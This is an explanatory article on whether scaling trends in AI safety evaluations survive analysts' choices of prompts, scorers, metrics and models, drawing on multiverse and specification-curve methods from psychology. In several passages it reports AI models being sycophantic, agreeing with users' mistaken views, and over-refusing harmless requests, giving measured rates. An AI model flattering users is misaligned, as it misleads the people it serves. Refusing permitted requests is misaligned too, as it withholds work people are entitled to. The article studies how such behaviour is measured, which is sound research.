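# Testing whether scaling trends in AI safety evaluations survive analyst choices

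## Scaling claims about safety and the choices behind them

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves badly in a particular way. The tester gives the model a set of questions or tasks and uses a scorer to decide which answers are unsafe. The scorer may be an answer key, a keyword rule, a human reader or a second language model. A metric turns the scored answers into one number, such as the percentage that are unsafe. Many standard tests cover everyday failings rather than catastrophes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested for social bias, untruthfulness, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with the view the user has expressed). Six leading models avoided sycophantic answers only 33.8 percent of the time on the sycophancy questions.

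A score of this kind describes one model, but many papers compare models of different sizes and claim that some safety property gets worse, gets better or appears suddenly as models grow. Each claim involves decisions about prompts, models, scoring and curve-fitting that another competent analyst might have made differently. Researchers can test whether the claim holds under those other decisions, using tools that come mostly from psychology.

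### What a scaling trend plots

The horizontal axis shows scale, usually measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Some papers instead use a general capability score, the release date or the length of a model's reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) chose compute because it tracks performance better than parameter count does. Their models ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, so the axis has to be logarithmic, with each step standing for a tenfold increase. They warned that comparing different developers' models by compute can mislead, because developers mix model size and training data in different proportions. The vertical axis shows the metric, such as accuracy or the share of unsafe answers.

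Three shapes of scaling trend have names. The first is inverse scaling, in which results get worse as scale increases. For example, when asked to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing error, small models usually copy the error, while larger ones more often correct it. McKenzie and colleagues define the term a little differently, as performance on a task that worsens while the model gets better at its training objective of predicting text. The two definitions mostly coincide because larger models generally predict text better.

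In U-shaped scaling, performance gets worse as models grow and then recovers. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found this pattern on ordinary quiz questions with a "not" inserted. They suggest, but did not test, that such tasks contain an easier task, which here is answering the question without the "not". In their explanation, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models ignore the "not" and so do worse than chance, and the largest models begin to take it into account. The recovery was modest, since even the best model stayed near chance.

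Emergence means that an ability or behaviour absent in smaller models seems to appear suddenly above some scale. For example, every model in a series up to a certain size might fail at three-digit addition, while the next one up gets most sums right.

The invented figures below, in percent correct, show the three side by side.

| Training compute (operations) | Inverse scaling | U-shaped scaling | Emergence |
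|--|--|--|--|
| 10²⁰ | 80 | 60 | 2 |
| 10²¹ | 71 | 48 | 3 |
| 10²² | 60 | 41 | 2 |
| 10²³ | 52 | 66 | 58 |

An analyst whose largest model was the one in the third row would report inverse scaling in the first two columns and no ability in the last.

Claims of inverse scaling are still appearing. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1 percent and large ones 41.5. This group contains only problems on which small models did better, so some gap was bound to appear. The problems made up 3.9 to 11.3 percent of each benchmark. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, describes inverse scaling as widespread and reports that cases persist when one model is twice the size of the other. However, when the smallest model in each family is compared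 with the largest, the smaller one is clearly ahead in only 9 of 666 cases. Both descriptions are accurate, but how common inverse scaling appears depends on which pairs of models the analyst compares.

### Why the direction of the line matters

A developer cannot test a model before it exists, but it can test several smaller ones, fit a line to the results and extend that line to larger models. It may then use the extended line to decide when precautions are due. Suppose a developer has resolved to add safeguards once a model gives unsafe answers to 20 percent of a test set, and the current model does so for 10 percent. If the rate rises 4 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 20 percent after a roughly 320-fold increase. If another reasonable way of fitting the same results gives a rise of 6 points, it reaches 20 percent after about a 46-fold increase.

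McKenzie and colleagues concluded from the reversals they found that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. Averaging many tests into one score does not make the result much safer to act on. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty interval of 0 to 0.88, and argued against using any such composite to decide whether to release a model.

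### The garden of forking paths

The statistical problem predates AI evaluation. Researchers commonly call a result significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. The crude way to abuse this rule is to run many tests and report the best result. Twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Most researchers don't do this, and Gelman and Loken (2013) were careful not to accuse them of it in *The garden of forking paths*. Their argument concerns analysts who run a single test.

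They write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for the whole bundle of decisions about exclusions, coding and comparisons. Four procedures are then possible:

- *T*(*y*): a single test, with nothing left to decide.
- *T*(*y*; φ): the analyst fixes φ before seeing any data.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the analyst runs one test but picks it after seeing the data, and would have picked another had the data come out differently.
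- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best, which is fishing.

Researchers tend to answer this criticism by saying that they never searched through many tests for a significant result, but that doesn't mean they fixed φ in advance. Gelman and Loken think that most of them choose their one test based on the data. This matters because a significance level describes what would happen over many hypothetical data sets, so it must account for the tests the analyst would have run on those.

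In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. The researcher could explain finding this pattern only among men, who may be more ideological, or only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. Party allegiance is measured on a seven-point scale, so the researcher also has to decide which scores count as Democrat and what to do with independents. Each decision is sensible, but each could have been made differently. An evaluator of AI models who finds no trend in accuracy and turns to a finer-grained metric, or who drops one model because its answers look garbled, is in much the same position.

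### Running every reasonable analysis

Preregistration fixes φ in advance, which stops the data from influencing the choice but still yields only one path out of many. Multiverse analysis instead runs all the reasonable paths. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, gives an example in which three ways to measure a variable, two ways to clean the data, three statistical models and two methods of estimation make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses of one question. Each complete set of choices is called a specification and yields one estimate. Analysts may have to exclude some combinations, because options that are defensible separately can be indefensible together, such as a strict rule for removing outliers and a complex model when the sample is small.

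Gelman and three psychologists at KU Leuven introduced multiverse analysis under that name in 2016. They applied it to a survey that Gelman and Loken had already criticised, in which ovulation appeared to make single women more liberal and married women more conservative. The re-analysis covered between 120 and 210 specifications, depending on the data set. The finding was highly sensitive to analysts' choices, especially the definition of "single".

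Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a similar method in *Specification Curve*, which plots the estimates from all specifications in order of size and shows the choices behind each one beneath. They include a specification if it is consistent with the theory, can be expected to be statistically valid and does not merely duplicate another. They tested the method on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Four letters had each criticized some part of the original analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues listed five decisions, including which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, which produced 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates pointed in the direction of the original claim, but only 37 were statistically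 significant in that direction. If names had no effect, a 5 percent test would on average produce about 43 such results by chance.

Because the specifications share the same data, no simple formula measures how surprising a whole curve is. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffle the names among the storms, which destroys any real connection, and rerun all 1,728 analyses. They repeat this many times to see what curves chance alone produces.

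A curve can also show which analytic decision changes the result. In *Analytic variability and multiverse analysis*, Poldrack fitted 48 statistical models to measurements of 333 penguins to test whether longer bills are also deeper. Most models showed that they are, but a minority showed the reverse, all of which omitted the bird's species. Longer bills are deeper within each species, but pooling the three species reverses the relation. Similarly, a trend that holds within every family of AI models may vanish or change sign when an analyst pools the families.

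The weakness of these methods is that someone must decide which specifications are reasonable. Two teams ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. One found that any association was small. The other disputed some of the first team's decisions, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this dispute in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* and conclude that the multiverse works best as a tool for reflection and criticism, and works badly for establishing facts when its analyses do not all address the same question. Agreement among 90 percent of specifications also does not make a conclusion 90 percent likely, since the specifications overlap heavily and some are better than others.

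### How much results move when others do the analysis

Another approach is to give the same data to independent analysts and let each choose how to analyse it. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) led the largest exercise of this kind to date in the fields they studied, reported in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They picked one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave the original data to at least five analysts per claim. The 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses.

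The analysts reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74 percent of re-analyses. In 24 percent they found no effect or could not tell, and in 2 percent they found the opposite effect. They matched the original effect size less often. Aczel and colleagues measured effect sizes in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and counted two as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. By that standard 34 percent of the re-analyses matched the original, and with a margin of 0.20, 57 percent did. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 for the original studies.

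The results look worse when counted by claim: all the analysts of a claim backed it in only 34 of the 100 cases (unrelated to the other 34 percent figure). Claims from experiments held up better than those from observational data. Self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference, and peer reviewers' ratings gave no sign that poor analyses had caused the spread.

The true spread may be wider, because Aczel and colleagues dropped studies whose original result they could not reproduce by the original method, and because the analysts had the published paper in front of them, which may have anchored their choices. Some analysts may also have enjoyed finding something new, which would have had the opposite effect. A rough prior from these figures is that a different analysis will often weaken a published result but seldom reverse it. Scaling trends may be less stable, because they often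 rest on a handful of models and because a small change in the test can alter the shape of the line, as the work on prompts below shows.

### The method reaches machine learning

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) brought multiverse analysis into machine learning. One of its cases was a dispute over whether Adam or stochastic gradient descent with momentum, two standard training algorithms, produces more accurate image classifiers. The answer depended almost entirely on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Gradient descent did better across a broad middle range of rates and Adam did better outside it, though with more uncertainty at the high end.

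Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, then applied the method to fairness, which is closer to safety evaluation. They built models that predict from US census data whether a person has public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as how to group incomes and which algorithm to train, gave 61,440 combinations. They scored each model by the largest gap between racial groups in its true or false positive rates, so 0 means equal rates and 1 means the largest possible gap. The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. About 31 percent of the variation came from the interaction between two decisions, how to split the data into training and test sets and where to put the cutoff for a positive prediction, which an analyst who varied one decision at a time would have missed.

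Next they kept the models fixed and changed only the evaluation. They either compared all racial groups or compared just the majority with everyone else, kept or dropped certain small groups, and tested on one of seven slices of the population, giving 28 ways to score each model. For 94.5 percent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9.

The 94.5 percent figure mostly measures how much freedom someone has to make a discriminatory model look fair, which is the concern Simson and colleagues raised. The score depends on the worst gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01 percent of the training data, so a few people can probably push the score to an extreme. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping groups, and a test on San Francisco alone shows only how the model performs there. Scores from honest evaluators who agreed on the population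 and the groups would differ by less.

### Choices before and after the data exist

Simson and colleagues separated the choices that shape a model from the choices that shape its score. For scaling trends, a similar distinction separates decisions made before the data are collected from those made after. The prompt wording, answer format and selection of models come before, because they determine which answers exist. The metric, fitted curve and threshold come after, as does the scorer if the raw answers have been kept and can be rescored.

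In survey research, a later critic usually can't change the first kind of choice. Nobody can rename the hurricanes, or go back to the same week of 2012 and ask the women in the ovulation survey a clearer question about their relationships. An AI evaluator can reword a question and put it to the same model, which will have no memory of the first version, and pay only for the computation. Gringras, working as a sole author, collected 60,112 scored evaluations in the main study alone, then ran matched items in multiple-choice and free-response formats. The change of format, together with the change of scorer it required, shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the benchmarks. Wei and colleagues took four tasks that still showed inverse scaling in their largest models and reran them with a single worked example in the prompt. Scaling became U-shaped on three of the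 tasks and flat on the fourth.

An outside analyst can easily re-run an evaluation but cannot add a model size that the developer never trained. Wei and colleagues had four sizes, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, so even a thousand specifications would have rested on four points. The new prompt may also change the question. Wei and colleagues point out that most people who use these models do not supply a worked example first, so the four original trends still describe what those users would see. Whether the two prompts are interchangeable or test different claims depends on which users the claim is about.

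## Stating the claim and listing the reasonable alternatives

The claim that "larger models are more sycophantic" is too vague to establish which prompts or scorers are interchangeable. Rohrer and colleagues count an unstated quantity of interest as one more choice open to researchers, who may try out different questions without noticing. An analyst can remove this choice by writing down the target quantity, the exact number the claim is about, before running anything. For a scaling trend, this means specifying the behaviour, the population of models, the scale axis and which feature of the trend matters.

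### From a loose claim to a target quantity

Suppose a test asks models whether false statements are true, once without comment and once after the user says they believe the statement. A small model accepts 40 percent of the falsehoods without comment and 50 percent when the user believes them. For a large model, the figures are 10 and 30 percent. An analyst who counts agreement with mistaken users will report that sycophancy fell from 50 to 30 percent. Another, who subtracts the no-comment rate, will report that it doubled from 10 to 20 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but the raw count includes errors due to ignorance, which become less common as models learn more, whereas the subtraction isolates the effect of the user's opinion.

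Psychologists have the same difficulty. Short and colleagues give the example of a behavioural task that researchers score either by the share of correct responses or by *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Both measures are common and respectable, but the share of correct responses captures overall accuracy, while *d*′ captures how well a person can tell two things apart, separately from their general readiness to answer yes.

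The population of models needs to be defined with the same care. "Larger models" might mean the larger models in one family or the larger ones among all models on sale, and it might or might not include base models, which haven't been trained as assistants. The claim may also be causal, meaning that if a developer trained its next model with ten times the compute and changed nothing else, that model would be more sycophantic. If developers give their largest models extra training against flattery, the models on sale could become less sycophantic with size even though size alone makes them more so. The trend among models on sale is what a customer needs to know when choosing between products, while a developer planning a training run needs to know the effect of size alone.

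The scale axis determines the slope's units. An analyst can convert a slope per tenfold increase in compute into a change per year only by assuming how fast compute grows.

The last part of the claim to state is which feature of the trend it describes. This may be only a direction (sycophancy rises with compute), a slope (it rises by 4 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute), or a crossing point (it reaches 20 percent at a particular amount of compute). The invented results below, given as the percentage of answers that are sycophantic, show that each of these claims can fail while the other two hold.

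| Analysis | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | Slope per tenfold increase | Reaches 20 percent at |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 4 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| B | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 10²³ |
| C | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| D | 12.0 | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 0.4 | outside the range |
| E | 12.0 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.8 | −0.4 | never |

Analysis B might come from a scorer that also counts half-hearted agreement. It has the same direction and slope as A but reaches 20 percent with about a thirtieth of the compute. C reaches 20 percent at the same compute as A, with twice the slope. D and E have opposite directions, but the claim that sycophancy changes by less than one point per tenfold increase in compute is true under both, and neither reaches 20 percent at any size tested. A developer who needs to know when to add safeguards therefore learns little from hearing that a trend is "robust"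 if the analyst checked only its direction.

To make the original claim testable, we might measure how much more often a model accepts a falsehood when the user believes it than when the user offers no comment on it. The claim would then be that, among one developer's assistant models, this gap grows by at least 2 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute.

### Listing the choices stage by stage

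With the target fixed, the analyst can list what could have been done differently. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a catalogue of 31 entries, in seven groups, for psychology-style experiments that treat AI models as participants. Three of the entries concern dishonest or careless reporting, such as leaving out pilot studies. The other 28 are listed here by stage, each with an example for the sycophancy claim.

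| Stage | Choices in Vaccaro's catalogue | Example for sycophancy |
|--|--|--|
| Selecting the model | Family, version, sampling settings, computation allowed per answer, base or fine-tuned | Include base models, or assistants only |
| Setting up its surroundings | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number of agents, timing and batching of requests | Clear the conversation between questions, or keep it |
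| Writing the prompt | Wording, worked examples, length of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions | The user "thinks" or "is certain" |
| Designing the experiment | Tasks, individual items, samples per condition | Ask each question once, or ten times |
| Processing the responses | Parsing and coding, refusals, rules for valid answers, retries | Drop refusals, or count them as not sycophantic |
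| Analysing the results | Outcome measure, aggregation, statistical test, covariates, number of metrics tried, exclusions | Weight questions equally, or topics equally |

Vaccaro describes most entries in the catalogue as abuses, such as adjusting the parsing rules after seeing which interpretation supports the hypothesis. An analyst testing a published trend can use the entries as a checklist of decisions and ask what the alternatives to each were. The catalogue covers behavioural experiments in general, so it has no entries for the scale axis, the range of model sizes, the fitted curve or the threshold. Anyone testing a scaling trend has to add these.

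Even a routine choice, such as how to count refusals, can reverse a result. Suppose a small model refuses 5 of 100 questions and gives 19 sycophantic answers, while a large model refuses 40 and gives 15. If the analyst drops the refusals, the sycophancy rate rises from 20 percent (19 of 95) for the small model to 25 percent (15 of 60) for the large one. If the analyst keeps them and counts them as not sycophantic, the rate falls from 19 to 15 percent. Which method is right depends on whether the claim is about sycophantic answers as a share of answers given or of questions asked.

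AI evaluations are cheap to rerun, which helps critics but, in Vaccaro's account, also makes it easy to search selectively for a result. Recruiting human participants costs enough to discourage endless reruns, and standard machine-learning benchmarks have fixed questions and metrics that leave less to adjust. Neither limit applies to experiments on AI agents. A paper may also report one model and one prompt without mentioning the dozens of others its author tried first. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents.

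### 2,430 versions of one experiment

To show how far the choices can move a result, Vaccaro ran an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. Psychologists have replicated it in humans many times. Vaccaro tested nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with:

- three system prompts, which gave the model a human-like persona, offered it an incentive or did neither;
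- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer;
- three ways of delivering the anchor, as an explicit comparison, embedded in the question or mentioned incidentally;
- five estimation questions;
- two rules for outliers, which kept or removed them.

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 configurations, each with its own anchoring index. An index of zero means the anchor had no effect, and a positive index means it pulled estimates towards it. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Vaccaro's results ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring by choosing different configurations.

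Testing several models, the usual safeguard, would not have helped much. Nine models can be grouped into 84 different sets of three, and a researcher who reported only a favourable set could truthfully write that the effect appeared in all three models.

Vaccaro offers the exercise only as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models really anchor. It illustrates well how much freedom a selective researcher has. It is weaker evidence that any particular finding is fragile, because much of the spread may be real. A model may know the answer to one question and have to guess at another, and two models may differ. Only the rule for outliers, the last factor of two, is a choice about how to analyse answers already collected. If the target quantity were the average effect across these five questions in one named model, most of the 2,430 results would be parts of that average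 rather than competing estimates of it.

### Which alternatives to admit

An alternative belongs in the same multiverse as the original choice if it measures the target quantity about as well. If it measures the same quantity worse, the analyst should leave it out, and if it measures something else, it needs a separate analysis. This rule condenses a framework from Del Giudice and Gangestad's *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021). They describe three ways alternatives can fail to be equivalent: the measures differ in quality, the analyses estimate different effects, or the analyses estimate the same effect with very different precision. They sort decisions into Type E (good reason to expect equivalence), Type N (good reason to expect non-equivalence) and Type U (too little information to say). Only Type E decisions should generate the specifications of a single multiverse. For Type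 U decisions, they recommend examining the alternatives separately, as open exploration.

Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker by a predictable amount. In the dispute over teenagers and digital technology, the team that found only a small association had measured well-being with more than 15,000 combinations of questionnaire items, many of them very short. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one full 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in its scores is not random error. They estimate 0.39 for four items and 0.14 for a single item. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.27 with the full questionnaire and 0.11 with one item.

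Scoring errors distort a scaling trend in a related way. If a scorer wrongly flags a fraction *a* of the non-sycophantic answers and misses a fraction *b* of the sycophantic ones, a true rate *p* is measured as *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 at every model size, the slope of 4 points in analysis A shrinks to 2.8. False alarms also raise the measured rate, so it reaches 20 percent with about one twenty-seventh of the compute that the true rate needs. Adding such a scorer to the multiverse would make the trend look weaker and the 20 percent rate look closer, but neither change would reflect real uncertainty about the models.

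Analyses that estimate different effects do even more harm, as Del Giudice and Gangestad showed by simulating 300 patients in whom inflammation directly raises depression, with a true standardised effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measure the inflammation, three moderately well and one badly. They first built a multiverse mechanically, from 19 ways of using the markers, all 16 combinations of four control variables and four rules for outliers. The resulting 1,216 specifications gave effects from −0.16 to 0.25. The median was 0.01 and only 27 percent were statistically significant, so a reader would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

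One control variable, fatigue, caused much of the trouble. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue, so among equally tired patients, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative association that cancels the real one. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the choices they could justify: two good combinations of markers, one set of controls without fatigue, and three rules for outliers. The six remaining specifications gave effects between 0.14 and 0.16, all significant. These effects fall short of 0.20 because even the better markers are imperfect.

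In a real study, nobody would know the true causes. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore ran a second set of six specifications, which assumed that fatigue leads to depression rather than the reverse. Under that assumption, an analyst looking for the direct effect should control for fatigue. Those six gave effects between −0.04 and 0.01. Sorting the specifications had reduced 1,216 results to two clear but conflicting answers. Choosing between them required knowing whether fatigue leads to depression or depression leads to fatigue, which the data could not show. An evaluator faces a similar problem when deciding whether to adjust a scaling trend for the amount of assistant training each model received. If developers train larger models more heavily because they are larger, the unadjusted trend includes the effect that size has through that training, and the adjusted trend leaves it out.

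Two analyses can estimate the same effect with different precision. Del Giudice and Gangestad mention a study of generosity in which alternative exclusion rules left between 114 and 300 participants. A trend fitted to three model sizes and one fitted to twelve also differ in precision, and a wide uncertainty interval around the first should not by itself count as a failure to confirm the second.

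Before this sorting, Short and colleagues suggest collecting the defensible analyses from published work or a panel of experts. They call an analysis defensible if its author could justify it to peer reviewers as the only analysis in the paper. Whether the analyst then narrows the set to equivalent analyses depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why published results on sycophancy conflict should keep every defensible method, since the conflict may come from differences between them, while someone testing whether one particular trend holds should keep only the equivalent ones. In both cases, Short and colleagues want analysts to publish the rejected combinations with the reasons for rejecting them. They also report that researchers disagree about the term "equivalent", and that some think equivalence is a matter of degree because any change in processing alters the data at least slightly.

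For the sycophancy claim defined above, paraphrases of a question are normally equivalent. A keyword rule that searches for "you're right" measures agreement worse than a careful reader does. Agreement with a user's political opinions, where no answer is false, is a different behaviour. Changing "I think" to "I am certain" may or may not put more pressure on the model, so it is a Type U decision, and the analyst should plot the two versions separately.

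### What padding does to a multiverse

In their re-analysis of the ovulation survey, Steegen et al. (2016) presented the multiverse as an extension of a familiar check, rerunning an analysis with and without the outliers, to every step of data processing. They expected most multiverses to be smaller than theirs, but later ones have included billions of specifications, and critics object that many of the additions are bad. If there are five decisions, each with two options of which only one is justified, the justified analysis is 1 specification in 32. With three options each, it is 1 in 243. The median of such a set mostly reflects the unjustified analyses, as it did with the simulated patients.

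Padding can also make a weak result look solid. Suppose a trend appears with one scorer but not with another equally good one. If the analyst adds nine trivial variations of the first scorer, ten of the eleven specifications will show the trend, but the variations add no new evidence. Short and colleagues warn of this false robustness and recommend reporting how similar the data sets from different specifications are.

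Even a carefully chosen set of analyses leaves readers unsure what to conclude from the spread of results. Hullman (2026), in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, sees no reason to expect researchers to agree more easily on a set of analyses than on one. This problem is becoming more pressing as AI agents make a multiverse trivially easy to produce. Hullman objects to analysts who run one to avoid the theoretical commitments that a single analysis would require.

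Rohrer and colleagues describe one proposed way to read the spread, which is to treat every result as a possible answer, however few specifications produced it. This prevents near-duplicate specifications from giving a result extra weight. But it makes sense only if every specification is justified, because one bad analysis can widen the range by any amount.

Defenders of large multiverses reply that critics assume knowledge they don't have. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, a book chapter on the method, points out that researchers almost never know the true model of how data arose. In 2025, two political scientists and the sociologist Katrin Auspurg argued over this. Auspurg reanalysed a study in which a very large number of models had given widely varying results. Rohrer and colleagues report that once she had chosen a clear target quantity, many of the models were no longer justified, and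 these had produced much of the variation. *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a summary by her research group, Quantitative Social Research, concludes that unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty and hide robust findings.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who conducted the original study, replied in *Reply to Auspurg* (2025) that researchers disagree about which choices are justified. Researchers on democracy, for example, use at least three rival indices and may reach different findings with each. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also pointed to Auspurg's own restricted set of models, which tested whether countries with more union members spend more on welfare. More than 65 percent of the estimates in that set were still not statistically significant. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the link between unions and spending is robust. It is a weaker defense of the original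 spread, because an estimate can miss significance through lack of precision, and because combining models that estimate different quantities still reveals little about the uncertainty in any one quantity. Their finding that results varied much more with the outcome measure or the sample than with the control variables may be more useful to evaluators. If this also holds for AI, the scorer, the metric and the selection of AI models deserve attention first.

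Del Giudice and Gangestad respond to the worry that analysts will admit only the specifications they like by requiring them to publish the reasons for each decision as well as the decision. Published reasons help readers to object, but they don't produce agreement. Rohrer and colleagues expect Type U decisions to be common, and think that researchers with different background knowledge may each end up with their own multiverse. Without preregistration, some researchers may also judge whether alternatives are equivalent by what suits their result.

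Evaluators of AI models can settle part of this by measurement. They can have people label a few hundred answers from small and large models, compare each scorer with the labels, and drop any scorer that makes clearly more errors. They need to do this before looking at any trends, so that they don't choose scorers for showing the steepest slope. Similarly, Del Giudice and Gangestad judged their doubtful blood marker by its correlation with the other markers, not by its correlation with depression. The person making a claim about sycophancy still has to decide whether it concerns false facts or political opinions, because labelling can't settle that.

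## Choosing prompts and answer formats

Evaluators put each benchmark question inside a template, which is text that stays the same throughout the test. The template may contain instructions, worked examples, permission to reason before answering, a word limit or a list of lettered options. Changing any of these can shift a model's score by many points. But a scaling trend compares scores between models, so a new template alters the trend only if it shifts the scores of large and small models by different amounts.

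### When a prompt effect changes the trend

The invented figures below give the percentage of sycophantic answers from two models under three templates.

| Template | Small model | Large model | Change with size |
|--|--|--|--|
| A | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| C | 38 | 30 | −8 |

An analyst who replaces A with B will find both models 10 points more sycophantic and the trend unchanged. Replacing A with C adds 18 points to the small model's rate and nothing to the large model's, so sycophancy now appears to fall with size. If *L* and *S* are the rates of the large and small models, then

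(*L*_C − *S*_C) − (*L*_A − *S*_A) = (*L*_C − *L*_A) − (*S*_C − *S*_A).

The left side is the change in the trend, and the right side is the template's effect on the large model minus its effect on the small one. Both equal −18 here. The change in the trend does not depend on the template's average effect across models.

Guessing alone can make the gap between two models smaller on multiple choice than on questions where they write their own answers. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of four-option questions correctly without seeing the options, and guesses at random on the rest when it sees them. It scores *k* when it writes its own answers and *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on multiple choice. A small model with a *k* of 20 percent scores 40 percent on multiple choice, and a large model with a *k* of 60 percent scores 70 percent. The gap between them is 40 points when they write their own answers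 and 30 points on multiple choice.

Scores near the top of the scale have a similar effect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gringras found that five models scored from 90.0 to 96.7 percent safe with multiple-choice questions and from 97.5 to 100 percent with open-ended ones. Any trend across those models would look flatter in the open-ended format, if only because the scores were so close to the maximum.

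### What the template settles

Wording affects scores most when it tells the model to watch for a particular kind of error. Gringras put each question through four model calls and changed only the reviewing instructions. The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. One of the tests was BBQ, whose questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, though only some of the passages contain the answer. Neutral instructions moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Under the aggressive wording, models replied that they could not tell in 31.6 percent of the cases where the passage contained the answer, up from 9.4 percent. A comparable instruction to look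 for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular errors. Instructions this strong change what the model is being asked to do, so they do not belong in the same multiverse as paraphrases.

Worked examples show a model what an answer should look like. They help base models most, but they can also reveal the trick of a task. Wei and colleagues added a single example, which turned three of four inverse trends U-shaped. That example may have clarified the answer format or revealed the trick.

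Evaluators usually give a model room to reason by adding a line that asks it to think step by step. Gringras found that adding this line changed five models' scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points on 200 questions from three benchmarks. All five were strong models, and smaller ones may respond differently.

Asking a model for a short answer is easy to confuse with capping its tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text. The request changes what the model writes, whereas the cap cuts the answer off whether or not it is finished, and so penalises whichever model writes most. In late 2024, government testing bodies from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model, each with eight worked examples, and got different results. The blog post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* recounts how they traced the differences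 to token limits and to the rules for extracting answers from the text.

The rules for extracting an answer letter from a response are part of the multiple-choice format too. Llama 4 tends to write out its reasoning before giving a letter. When Gringras scored the last letter in each response instead of the first, Llama's BBQ accuracy in one test rose from 76.7 to 93.0 percent, while the other models' accuracy barely changed. In a side experiment, a faulty rule counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter and produced a 48-point gap between two pieces of software. Correcting the rule reduced the gap to 15 points. If larger models write longer answers, a fault like this will produce a scaling trend.

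### The scaffolding study

The experiment behind most of these figures set out to test something else. A scaffold is software that wraps a model in extra steps, and Gringras wanted to know whether safety scores survive it. Each of the six models answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test, and a test of over-refusal that combines two published sets. Each did so in four set-ups:

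- a direct question;
- ReAct, which lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop;
- a multi-agent arrangement, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer;
- map-reduce, which splits the question into parts, hands them to separate calls and combines the results.

Gringras started with 62,808 answers and excluded 2,696, including 2,000 that had come from the wrong Gemini model, which left 60,112. He had preregistered the main hypotheses and a margin of 2 percentage points for equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore.

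ReAct and the multi-agent set-up each lowered the pooled safety rate by 0.8 points, within the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9 to 68.6 percent. Part of this drop came from an unintended change of format. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, at most 4 percent of the inputs to the separate calls contained the lettered options. On a subset of questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4.

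The pooled figures also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent while Llama 4 rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. Opus's lead shrank from 38.0 points when the models were asked directly to 2.4 points under map-reduce. If the two models had been different sizes from one family, the scaling trend would have nearly disappeared.

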